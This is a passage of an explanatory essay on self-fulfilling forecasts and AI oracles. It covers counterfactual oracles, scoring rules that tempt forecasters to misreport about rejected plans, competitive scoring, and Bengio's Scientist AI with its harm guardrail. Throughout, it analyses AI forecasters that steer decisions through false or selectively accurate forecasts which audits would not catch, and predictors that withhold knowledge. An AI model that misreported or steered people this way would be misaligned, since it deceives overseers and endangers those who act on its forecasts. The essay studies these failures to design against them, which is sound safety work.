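If the model is certain that people will read its answer, the numerator and denominator on the right are both zero, so the formula gives no result. Any answer would then fit equally well, and a hidden preference could determine which one the model gives. Actually erasing some answers before anyone reads them prevents this by keeping the denominator above zero.

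### Other AI systems in the imagined world

Hubinger and colleagues consider another problem more serious. Even if nobody reads the model's answer, other AI systems in the imagined world may predict it, and people may act on those predictions. The unread answer would then still be connected to events. They conclude that the model should imagine a world with no powerful AI systems, and they doubt that merely asking it to assume people ignore its output would work.

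This matters very little for a flood, because AI systems' guesses about one another don't affect the river. It matters more for share prices and elections, where outcomes depend on what people expect and many people may consult similar models.

Imagining a world without AI also makes the forecast less useful. If language-model agents ran the town's pumps, as they did in the simulated sewer network in eastern China, removing them would change the flood risk. Rubi and Johannes add that such a world might still produce good research on AI safety but would be a poor guide to AI policy. Nobody can train an oracle on that world directly, because no random draw can make every AI system disappear for a week. Hubinger and colleagues also discuss asking only about the past, which a prediction can't affect. That may suit a research question, but it won't help a town that needs a forecast of tomorrow's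 storm.

Rubi and Johannes make a more modest proposal, which is to replace the hidden answer with a substitute forecast from some basic, fixed method. People in the imagined world would read the substitute, and the oracle would predict what happens next. They would then have less reason to look for another oracle. If the substitute forecast for the company is 6, the oracle says 7.8. The company earns 8.88 after investors read that, so the error is 1.08, compared with 1.8 when the oracle assumed that nobody read anything. The substitute still has to come from somebody other than the oracle, because otherwise the oracle could influence the result by choosing it.

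### A world the reader is not in

Heitzig objects to the question itself, however well the oracle answers it. A person who asks how likely an event is, assuming that nobody learns the answer, plans to read the answer and so already knows that the assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer can be correct under that assumption and still be wrong about the actual situation. For example, the founder reads that her startup has a 40 percent chance, but the chance has dropped to 31 percent because she and her investors have read the forecast.

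The objection is right about readers who want to know what will happen to them, but it is much weaker for readers who want a baseline. Officials deciding whether to open the gates need to know how likely the town is to flood if they do nothing, and 0.40 is that probability, even though they are about to make it untrue. The objection doesn't apply where people's beliefs don't affect the outcome, as with the chance of rain.

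The criticism does not apply equally to everyone Heitzig names. He lists Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, among those who would ask only counterfactual questions. But they ask how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, q. If the system then publishes q, the reader is in the world the question described. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* fits his description better, since it suggests asking about a world in which someone immediately deletes the output. It also suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer could cause harm. The second copy can't assume that nobody reads the answer, because it has to predict what happens when people read it.

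Heitzig would prefer the oracle to report a range that accounts for how readers react to it. Under certain conditions, his rule gives a range from the outcome with no answer to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at that outcome and questioning the oracle repeatedly. For the company that would earn 6 with no answer, the range would be 6 to 10.5, provided investors don't react more strongly to a range than to the figures within it. The counterfactual oracle would answer 6, the bottom of the range, and the 7.8 that the company earns after investors read that answer falls inside it.

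## Does forecasting each candidate plan separately solve the problem?

An AI planner could report one forecast per plan, such as a flood risk of 0.05 with the gates open and 0.40 with them shut, and leave the decision to officials. A reader commenting on Rubi and Johannes' post had always pictured oracles working this way, with someone giving the AI a plan and the AI predicting how the plan would turn out.

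A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The forecasts for candidate plans are for people to read and act on, and the forecast for the plan they adopt should match what happens next.

### Why fixing the plan helps

If officials open the gates whenever the published risk is 20 percent or more, no single published figure can be accurate. A pair of forecasts avoids this because each one assumes a decision. The risk is 5 percent if officials open the gates and 40 percent if they leave them shut, as forecast. Publishing the pair may affect which figure applies, but it doesn't change either figure.

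Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50 percent therefore leads to few cases, while a forecast of 50 percent or less leads to many, so any single forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a separate forecast for each policy, with many cases certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policy makers then impose distancing, and cases stay low, as forecast.

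Epidemiologists had to separate the two kinds of question during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* distinguishes forecasts of future cases, hospitalisations and deaths from work on scenarios. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes the US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has collected scenario projections since December 2020. Each team gives probabilities under several scenarios, most of which combine two factors, such as vaccination rates and new variants. These projections resemble the climate panel's, but nobody chooses whether a new variant appears, so a health department still has to judge which scenarios are likely.

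Another way to avoid the problem is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland by Bracher and colleagues, which covered only the next few weeks, when new policies would have had little effect on the numbers. Such short-term forecasts don't help a planner whose plans take months to work.

Separate forecasts can also end the cycle in which the town's published risk switched between 0.40 and 0.05 at every retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining produces correct forecasts if the forecast affects the outcome only through the plan and every plan has some chance of adoption. The river town doesn't meet the second condition, because officials who read a risk of 0.05 with the gates open and 0.40 with them shut will open them every time. The planner will then get no new data on shut gates.

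### When a forecast bypasses the plan

Boeken and colleagues represent these situations as causal graphs, with arrows from each variable to whatever it influences. They prove that a graph guarantees correct forecasts for each plan exactly when the plan separates the forecast from the outcome. This means that once the plan is fixed, the forecast has no remaining connection to the outcome:

P(Y | plan, do(F)) = P(Y | plan).

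To prove that the condition is necessary, they suppose that some path leads from the forecast to the outcome without passing through the plan. They then construct a world in which something on that path reacts in a way that makes every forecast wrong.

Residents could do this in the river town. Suppose the gates are open, the flood risk is 5 percent, and the planner publishes the expected number of people caught at home by a flood. If the published number is above 20, residents get scared and only 100 stay, so the true number is 5. If it is 20 or lower, 900 stay and the true number is 45. No forecast can be correct, even though the gates stay open throughout.

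Publishing a forecast rarely has an effect so perverse that no forecast can be accurate. If residents' reactions change gradually as the forecast changes, each plan has at least one self-consistent forecast, which remains true when published, but the planner may still score better with a false one. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a central bank could ask for separate forecasts with and without an emergency loan, but depositors would still react to whatever the bank published.

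The planner can remove this effect by specifying the residents' response as well as the gates' position in each forecast. With the gates open, it would forecast 5 people in flooded homes if 100 residents stay and 45 if 900 stay. Both forecasts are correct whatever residents read. Officials then have to predict how residents will respond, which is the hard part of the original question. The number of forecasts also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations.

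A forecast can also influence the outcome when the plan is vague. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. If the forecaster predicts that the professor won't enjoy the meal, the professor may become more likely to order something cheap. The plan "Open the gates" has the same weakness if officials decide how far to open them after reading the forecast for the village.

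The plan and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause, such as the engineers' radar image, unless the planner can forecast under do(plan).

### Nobody tests the rejected plan

Even when a correct forecast exists for every plan, the planner may score better by reporting a false forecast. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. Officials adopt whichever has the higher reported probability of success. They can score only that plan's forecast, because they never find out what the other plan would have done.

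If the planner reports honestly, officials adopt A, and the planner's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, officials adopt B, and the expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The planner therefore improves its score by misreporting A's chances, which leads officials to reject a plan that is six times as likely to succeed.

If the planner did this in 100 similar decisions, about ten of the adopted plans would succeed, as it had forecast. An auditor who compared its forecasts with the results would find no fault, because every false forecast would be about a plan that nobody tried. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

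The planner may also gain by misreporting its forecast for the plan officials adopt, depending on how they choose. Suppose they adopt B only if its reported chance is at least 0.2 and A's is lower than that, and otherwise adopt A. The planner can report 0 for A and 0.2 for B. Its expected error is then 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is still lower than 0.24. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule this out for every way people might respond to forecasts, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the plan.

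Forecasters in markets can have a different reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Its market rewards each expert for improving on the previous forecast, and currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade thinks solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the wind forecast. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert is rewarded for improving the solar forecast. The lie earns the expert 2/9 of a point on average and leaves the company with the worse investment.

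In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem isn't limited to squared error. If the decision-maker always adopts the plan with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can both make honesty about the adopted plan strictly best for a single forecaster and avoid rewarding lies about the other plans. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, whether good or bad.

The reason is easiest to see when a plan can only succeed or fail. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast for a plan that succeeds with probability q. Strictly proper rules make G curve upwards, and symmetry makes G(q) equal to G(1 − q), so G is lowest at one half. An honest forecaster therefore always has a lower expected score on a plan that succeeds half the time than on one that succeeds a quarter of the time, but officials prefer the plan that succeeds half the time. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026),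 which studies how to pay human and AI advisers, still treats the theorem as a known limit. All the ways around the theorem change one of its assumptions.

### Sometimes adopting the worse plan

Officials could occasionally adopt a plan that looks worse, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that officials must also divide each score by the probability of adopting the plan it was for. The table shows why, assuming that officials who randomise adopt the better-looking plan 95 percent of the time.

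| Method | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty if reporting 0 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the better-looking plan | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Adopt the other plan 5 percent of the time | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Same, with each penalty divided by the plan's probability | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Randomising alone isn't enough because officials rarely test the false forecast for A. Dividing by 0.05 makes that rare test count twenty times as much. If officials adopt plan a with probability d(a), the expected penalty is

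Σ d(a) × penalty(a)/d(a) = Σ penalty(a),

so their choice cancels out. The planner gets the best expected score by being honest about both plans, whichever one they're likely to adopt.

Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make honesty about every plan an expert's single best choice only if every plan has some chance of being adopted. If officials would never adopt a particular plan, two experts who disagree only about that plan expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them prefer to report their own belief.

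This requirement is harsh when one of the plans is terrible. If one plan were to evacuate nobody and open every gate, the town would occasionally have to carry it out. Making that draw very unlikely creates another problem, because a one-in-a-million chance multiplies the score by a million. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to acting on a bad draw, and that learning from very unlikely draws takes enormous amounts of data.

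Randomising works better where mistakes do little harm and decisions are frequent. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same division by probability to machine learning problems where a system picks an option and sees only that option's result.

The town might instead use a substitute for the missing outcome. After each storm, engineers could enter the measured rainfall into a simulator, run it with the gates open and with them shut, and score both forecasts against the results. The planner would then gain nothing by changing the officials' decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* lists proxy outcomes as one of the known ways around the theorem. However, the planner would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

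### Rewarding results

Designers can also make the scoring rule depend on which outcomes are good. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends a plan and forecasts its results. They show that suitable scoring rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project.

Suppose officials offer 100 shares, priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1, and each share pays $1 if the adopted plan succeeds. If an expert recommends A, they will buy the shares that cost up to 60 cents, for an expected profit of $17.70. If they recommend B, they will buy only ten shares, for an expected profit of 45 cents. The expert therefore recommends A, and officials can infer from the number of shares bought that the expert gives A a 0.6 probability of success.

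With this method, officials can't reward accuracy about much else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward only the right recommendation and an honest report of its expected value to the decision-maker. (It can also reward predictions of evidence that the recommendation doesn't affect.) For example, a certain loss of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million have the same expected cost. If officials care only about expected cost, the planner has no strict incentive to report which of the two they face. Any extra reward for describing the losses accurately would give it an incentive to recommend plans whose losses are easy to predict.

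Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where the best plan is clearly better than the rest. The planner earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make up for recommending a worse plan. The expected values of A and B differ by 0.5, so the bonus could be 0.4 × (1 − squared error). An honest planner then has an expected score of 0.904 if it recommends A and 0.464 if it recommends B. This avoids Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit because the designers know in advance that the plans aren't nearly tied. They might know this about a risky operation, but probably not about six similar gate schedules.

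The deeper problem is that somebody has to specify how good each outcome is. Officials would have to decide how many flooded homes in the village equal one in the town, and how heavily to count a death. Hudson points out that specifying human values this way is a famously difficult part of AI alignment. A planner that is rewarded for results also has a goal for what happens in the world, whereas an oracle was attractive partly because it could help people without one.

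### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, so one can gain only what the other loses. If officials switch to a more predictable plan, both forecasters become more accurate by the same amount, so neither score changes.

Suppose officials use the most favourable forecast they receive for each plan. If one forecaster reports 0 for plan A and its rival honestly reports 0.6, officials still adopt A. The liar's expected error is then 0.60, which is 0.36 more than the rival's 0.24. If both report 0 for A, officials adopt B and the two tie, but either could gain a 0.36 advantage by honestly reporting 0.6 for A instead. A forecaster can also get officials to adopt B, a bad plan, by reporting 0.9 for it, but will lose to a rival who reports 0.1.

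Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its report while the other's stays the same, officials adopt the best plan and both forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that no symmetric rule can achieve this unless it is zero-sum. Designers therefore shouldn't expect a system trained only for accuracy to develop this kind of honesty by accident.

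The theorem allows small errors in forecasts for rejected plans, though large ones are risky for a forecaster because a rival can sometimes exploit them. If officials always open the gates, they can rely on the 0.05, but they never test the 0.40 that they need as a baseline. Hudson proposes randomising a little among plans that officials would be willing to adopt. With two or more forecasters, this gives each a strict incentive to be honest about all of those plans, and officials never have to risk a disastrous one.

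Competition also makes detailed plans easier to handle. To search a long list of plans, officials split it in half, ask for forecasts for each half, keep the better half and repeat. They can find the best of 1,000 plans in about ten comparisons, and Hudson shows that the forecasters remain honest throughout.

A small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes supports the theory. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user usually chose actions with good forecasts, and training let the models improve their scores by influencing that choice. Models trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training against a rival, accuracy across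 all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence. Competition against an exact copy did about as well as removing the reward. The results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny and contained no real data.

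The theory's main gap is that it assumes the forecasters share the same information. Suppose one knows that B's chance is 0.1, while its rival believes it is 0.5, and both know that A's is 0.6. Officials average the two forecasts for each plan. If the rival reports honestly, the better-informed forecaster can report 0 for A and 0.11 for B, which brings the averages to 0.30 and 0.305. Officials then adopt B, and the better-informed forecaster beats its rival by 0.16. If it had also been honest, officials would have adopted A and the two would have tied. As with the solar expert, the forecaster gains by steering people towards the plan that others have misjudged. This trick fails if officials use the most favourable forecast for each plan, but Hudson has not yet proved that any version stays honest when information differs. In the simulation, one network's two predictions differed slightly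 without becoming manipulative.

### Scoring only the avoidable error

The planner favors plan B because the unavoidable part of its expected squared error, q(1 − q), is smaller under B than under A. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating that part and subtracting it, which leaves only (p − q)², the penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q. An honest planner then expects a penalty of zero under either plan, so it gains nothing from steering officials to B.

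Officials don't know q, so they need several results that followed the same forecast. If n results follow the adoption of a plan and a fraction s of them are successes, the estimated penalty for that plan is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Over many repetitions this averages exactly (p − q)², even when n is only 2. But with so few results, the penalty depends mostly on luck. A planner that correctly forecasts 0.6 for A gets a penalty of 0.16 if both attempts succeed, −0.24 if one does and 0.36 if neither does. Its penalties average zero over many repetitions, while those of a planner that wrongly forecasts 0.5 average 0.01. A hospital with hundreds of similar patients could detect that difference, but a town with a few severe storms each decade couldn't.

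The method also doesn't punish lies about rejected plans. If the planner reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, officials adopt B and the expected penalty is still zero. Lying now scores the same as honesty, so anything else that favours B could lead the planner to lie.

### A planner that prefers one of the plans

All these scoring methods assume that the forecaster cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who also cares which decision follows, and who might therefore misreport to get the one they prefer. Chen and colleagues explain the proposed remedy, which is to compensate the expert for whatever they lose when the decision-maker chooses something else, so that they no longer care which option is chosen.

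*Beyond Self-Resolution* turns this into a condition that designers could try to check. An adviser's expected reward for honesty must exceed the most it could gain from getting its preferred decision, plus an allowance for any influence it has over the record used to score it. If payments run from 0 to 1 and the adviser can shift the recorded chance of success by up to 5 percentage points, that allowance is 0.10. A planner that helps write the damage report after a flood could easily have that much influence.

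Officials can give the damage report to somebody else. Compensating the planner is harder because its designers would have to know which plans it prefers and how strongly. A planner that wanted a particular plan adopted might have reason to hide those preferences too.

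## Can a system predict its own influence without exploiting it?

The scoring methods in the last section reward a forecaster according to what happens after people read its forecast, then adjust the reward so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering those people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose removing that reward altogether. Their design, Scientist AI, can predict the effects of its answers, but its training never depends on their actual effects.

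*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed the idea in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues gave a formal argument for it in June 2026. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal, is developing the system. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as still under construction.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. The player could forecast a defeat and then lose on purpose to be proved right.

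### Training on a fixed record

The design centers on a predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). It learns from a fixed set of n records, Dₙ. Before training, an automatic process separates facts, such as measurements, from communication acts, which record who said what. If an engineer writes that the village will stay dry, the record shows only that the engineer wrote it, and the predictor still has to estimate whether the village will stay dry. This separation should help the system learn from human writing without copying the goals and flattery in it.

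The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours simpler ones. It then gives more weight to the models that best explain the records:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Once the prior and the records are fixed, every question has one correct answer, which doesn't depend on what people would do after reading it. Nobody can compute that answer exactly for a realistic world, so training only approximates it.

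Bengio and colleagues write Q̃ for the answer the system releases, as distinct from the predictor's estimate. The predictor has to learn to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

which is the probability of y if the system releases q. Because the release is an intervention, it can change predictions about the future but not about the past. For the startup with three self-consistent forecasts, a good predictor would report that announcing 0.4 leads to a 31 percent chance of success and announcing 0.9 leads to a 90 percent chance. Its training gives it no reason to prefer either announcement.

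To keep a predictor from learning to exploit its influence, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects it for the consequences of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as building several forecasters and keeping whichever had the lowest error after release. Developers may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

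Repeated runs don't have to cause the drift that lowered the startup oracle's forecast from 0.40 to 0.10. That oracle treated each new success rate as a new estimate of the same quantity. If the records include each announcement, a new predictor can learn that 31 percent of startups succeed after an announcement of 0.40, and keep 0.40 as its estimate for startups that receive no forecast.

The effects of announcements that nobody has made are harder to learn. The predictor would have to generalise from similar cases, such as investors' reactions to human analysts. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers about such hypothetical announcements as an open problem. A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong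 about how readers will react.

### The scaffold chooses what to release

For a released answer to remain correct after people read it, it must satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

This is the earlier condition for a self-consistent forecast, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction. The predictor doesn't have to satisfy this condition, because it has one correct answer for each value of q. The condition matters only when something must choose which q to release.

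That job belongs to the scaffold, a separate program that calls the predictor and follows explicit rules. The rules may use the predictor's accuracy on the fixed data, how nearly an answer satisfies the condition, or the predicted risk of harm. The startup's self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the rules count a failed startup as a harm, the scaffold will release 0.9, and the startup will probably succeed. This steers the outcome, but through a rule that people chose and others can inspect.

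If no answer satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release one that comes close. In the river town, officials open the gates if the published risk is 20 percent or more. A published figure of 20 percent differs from the real risk by 15 points, and any lower figure differs by more than 20. A scaffold that minimises the gap therefore publishes 20 percent, and officials open the gates.

With a cut-off of 30 percent, the same rule leaves the gates shut, because publishing 30 percent would give a gap of 25 points, while publishing just under 30 percent gives a gap of just over 10. An auditor could easily approve this rule as a harmless preference for accuracy, even though it leaves the town with a 40 percent risk of flooding. Auditors would need to check what a rule does in particular cases as well as its wording.

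### A random walk that the predictor could steer

Training might give a predictor a preference for some outcomes even if nobody writes one into the reward. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures differ only in their labels under the prior, swapping the labels must not change the predictor's answers. They illustrate this with a random walk.

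A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step right or left each turn. Before each step, the system publishes q, the probability of a step to the right. The real probability is then q, except that it can't go below ¼ or above ¾. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, which would make the probability 1 − q, but the rest of the example requires q.)

Every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore comes true. A system could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. The marker would move right by half a step per turn on average, reach +10 after about 20 turns, and stay near it. Since every forecast would be correct, checking the system's accuracy would not reveal the steering.

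Now swap left and right. The random draws behind the steps are equally likely in the mirrored world, and the example assumes that the prior over published forecasts is symmetric too. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give a step right from position z the same probability as a step left from −z:

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½ be the push to the right. The equation becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) must be zero. Steering to +10 violates this equation because it needs a push of 0.25 at zero. It also needs the same push at −3 as at +3, where the equation requires opposite pushes.

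The example has two limits. The first is that the rule still lets a system steer toward a target that stays the same when left and right are swapped. A system that publishes 0.25 when the marker is right of zero and 0.75 when it is left of zero obeys the rule and keeps the marker near zero. A system that publishes 0.75 on the right, 0.25 on the left and 0.5 at zero also obeys the rule, but it drives the marker far away in a direction set by chance. If the marker's distance from zero caused the harm, this symmetry would offer no protection.

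The protection is also limited by how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's questions can express them. Bengio and colleagues analyse neither. In a variant, they put the marker on a ring and randomise its starting position. The predictor then can't favour any position, because a rotation can turn each one into any other. Real decisions rarely have so much symmetry. The swap works only between futures that the prior treats as equally likely, and "the village floods" and "the village stays dry" hardly ever have the same prior probability.

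Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained predictor almost certainly isn't. They therefore require only that training treat mirrored predictors alike, which they acknowledge is hard to test from outside.

### The guardrail compares releasing with withholding

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of a harmful event, H, in two cases: if the system releases q, and if it releases nothing. It compares them in log-odds, where logit(P) = ln(P / (1 − P)):

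Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃ = no prediction)).

Here c is the context, and a negative Δ counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold, α, the system withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps will work. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure will cause a harm on the designers' list, so the user gets no prediction. If that harm had a 1 percent chance of happening without the release, Δ would be about 3.7.

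Log-odds make the guardrail very sensitive to increases in small risks.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Treating these increases as about equally serious makes sense if H is a global catastrophe, but less sense if H is a flooded basement.

The middle row gives the river village's risks when officials who read the gate plan adopt it half the time. With α = 1, the guardrail would withhold the plan. If the designers had instead defined H as a flood in the town, the plan would pass, because releasing it lowers the town's flood risk from 0.40 to 0.225.

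Withholding the plan also leaves the town with its 40 percent risk. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where withholding is dangerous need separate analysis. This assumption seriously limits the framework's use for planning, since people often ask for a plan because doing nothing is dangerous.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.05, each stays below a threshold of 0.1, but together they could multiply the odds by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase. They have to assume that even an exact posterior would stay within this limit, because checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee it.

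### What the safety theorem assumes

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so if the predictor underestimated certain harms, harmful answers could pass the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers would raise the log-odds of H, calculated from the exact posterior, by more than A_safe. Their theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

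They group all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but nobody can compute either number in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm the value.

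The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 turns of conversation that a guardrail wrongly approves. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

The number is so small because their illustration assumes the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't. A single false generalisation, such as "gentle flattery is harmless", could cause every mistake. They expect errors that broad to raise the training loss and contradict the predictor's answers to related questions. That is plausible when there is plenty of data about a harm, but less so when there is little.

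The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. The argument also assumes a neutral prior, data that nobody has selected to steer the outcome, and a predictor that starts as a random network. A developer who started from an existing language model would need a new argument that dangerous predictors are rare at the start.

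For readers who doubt the claim about C_bad, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as that posterior would be. The result doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor partway through training.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the theorem as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem covers hidden goals in one predictor, but not deliberate misuse or several predictors that affect one another, as the two firms' counterfactual oracles did.

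It also doesn't cover mistakes by a predictor with no hidden goal. Suppose the predictor has data on few storms with the gates open and estimates the village's risk under the plan at 0.05 instead of 0.30. If officials adopt the plan half the time, the guardrail calculates a Δ of about 0.6 instead of 2.2, so the plan passes a threshold of 1 even though it endangers the village.

The theorem also does not cover agents built on the predictor, and a planner could be one of these. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio explained how to build such an agent. The system would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on these estimates. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can show such an agent to be safe.

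This is close to Karnofsky's loop, with a disinterested predictor supplying the forecasts. The predictor has no incentive to mislead, but the search will tend to pick plans whose risks the predictor has underestimated. Suppose 100 gate schedules are equally dangerous to the village, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The schedule that looks safest will on average look about 12.5 points safer than it is.

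### Objections to the design

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. An AI that grades chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest.

Another participant replied that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs to cause certain results, so it would change them if people planned to respond differently, whereas an oracle's answers depend only on what is true. The participant set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the released answer does depend on people's responses because it has to remain correct after they react. The 2026 design keeps this dependence and handles it through a rule in the scaffold that people can inspect.

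The critic also suggested that errors in a system's model of the world could act like persistent goals. In the startup example, a predictor that consistently overestimated the effect of pessimistic forecasts could lead the scaffold to release optimistic ones. Many startups would then succeed, much as if that were the predictor's goal. Removing the reward for influence wouldn't correct such errors.

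A different worry is that training a system to predict may produce an agent, because agents predict well. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter objected that developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than putting an agent in a box and asking it for predictions. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their results, because consequentialist reasoning is so general.

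Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. Their rarity alone doesn't show that training will avoid them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still finds them. The risk depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among equally accurate ones, which is why the theorem compares predictors with similar loss. The objection therefore challenges the claim that R_shell is small, and nobody has measured R_shell for a realistic system.

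"ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out. Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor support its answers with statements in ordinary language, and then check the probability of each one. They acknowledge that some internal knowledge may never appear in words. According to a summary of the talk, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That could still be a serious problem for the village if the system withholds the fact that the plan will flood it.

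Some doubt that the design can compete with ordinary agents, which can run experiments and gather information. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can do both while the predictor stays disinterested. In the online discussion, one participant accepted that training on outcomes over long periods makes dangerous agents more likely. Another replied that a less agentic system may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power could make agency more likely.

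Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio hopes to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. He argues that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is certain to work.

### Heitzig's range of answers

Bengio and colleagues let people write the rule that chooses among self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig proposes a rule that has the oracle report a set of forecasts instead of one, so that it doesn't have to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues had made a similar suggestion in a footnote, to pick the least committal answer about the future.

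Requiring the outcome to fall somewhere in the reported set is not enough. For the startup, the single forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

Heitzig's condition takes account of readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who reads "10 to 40 percent" may act as though the answer were 10 percent. Let f(C′) be the probability of the event if readers act on C′, which can be any part of the reported set C. The set is self-consistent if

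C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

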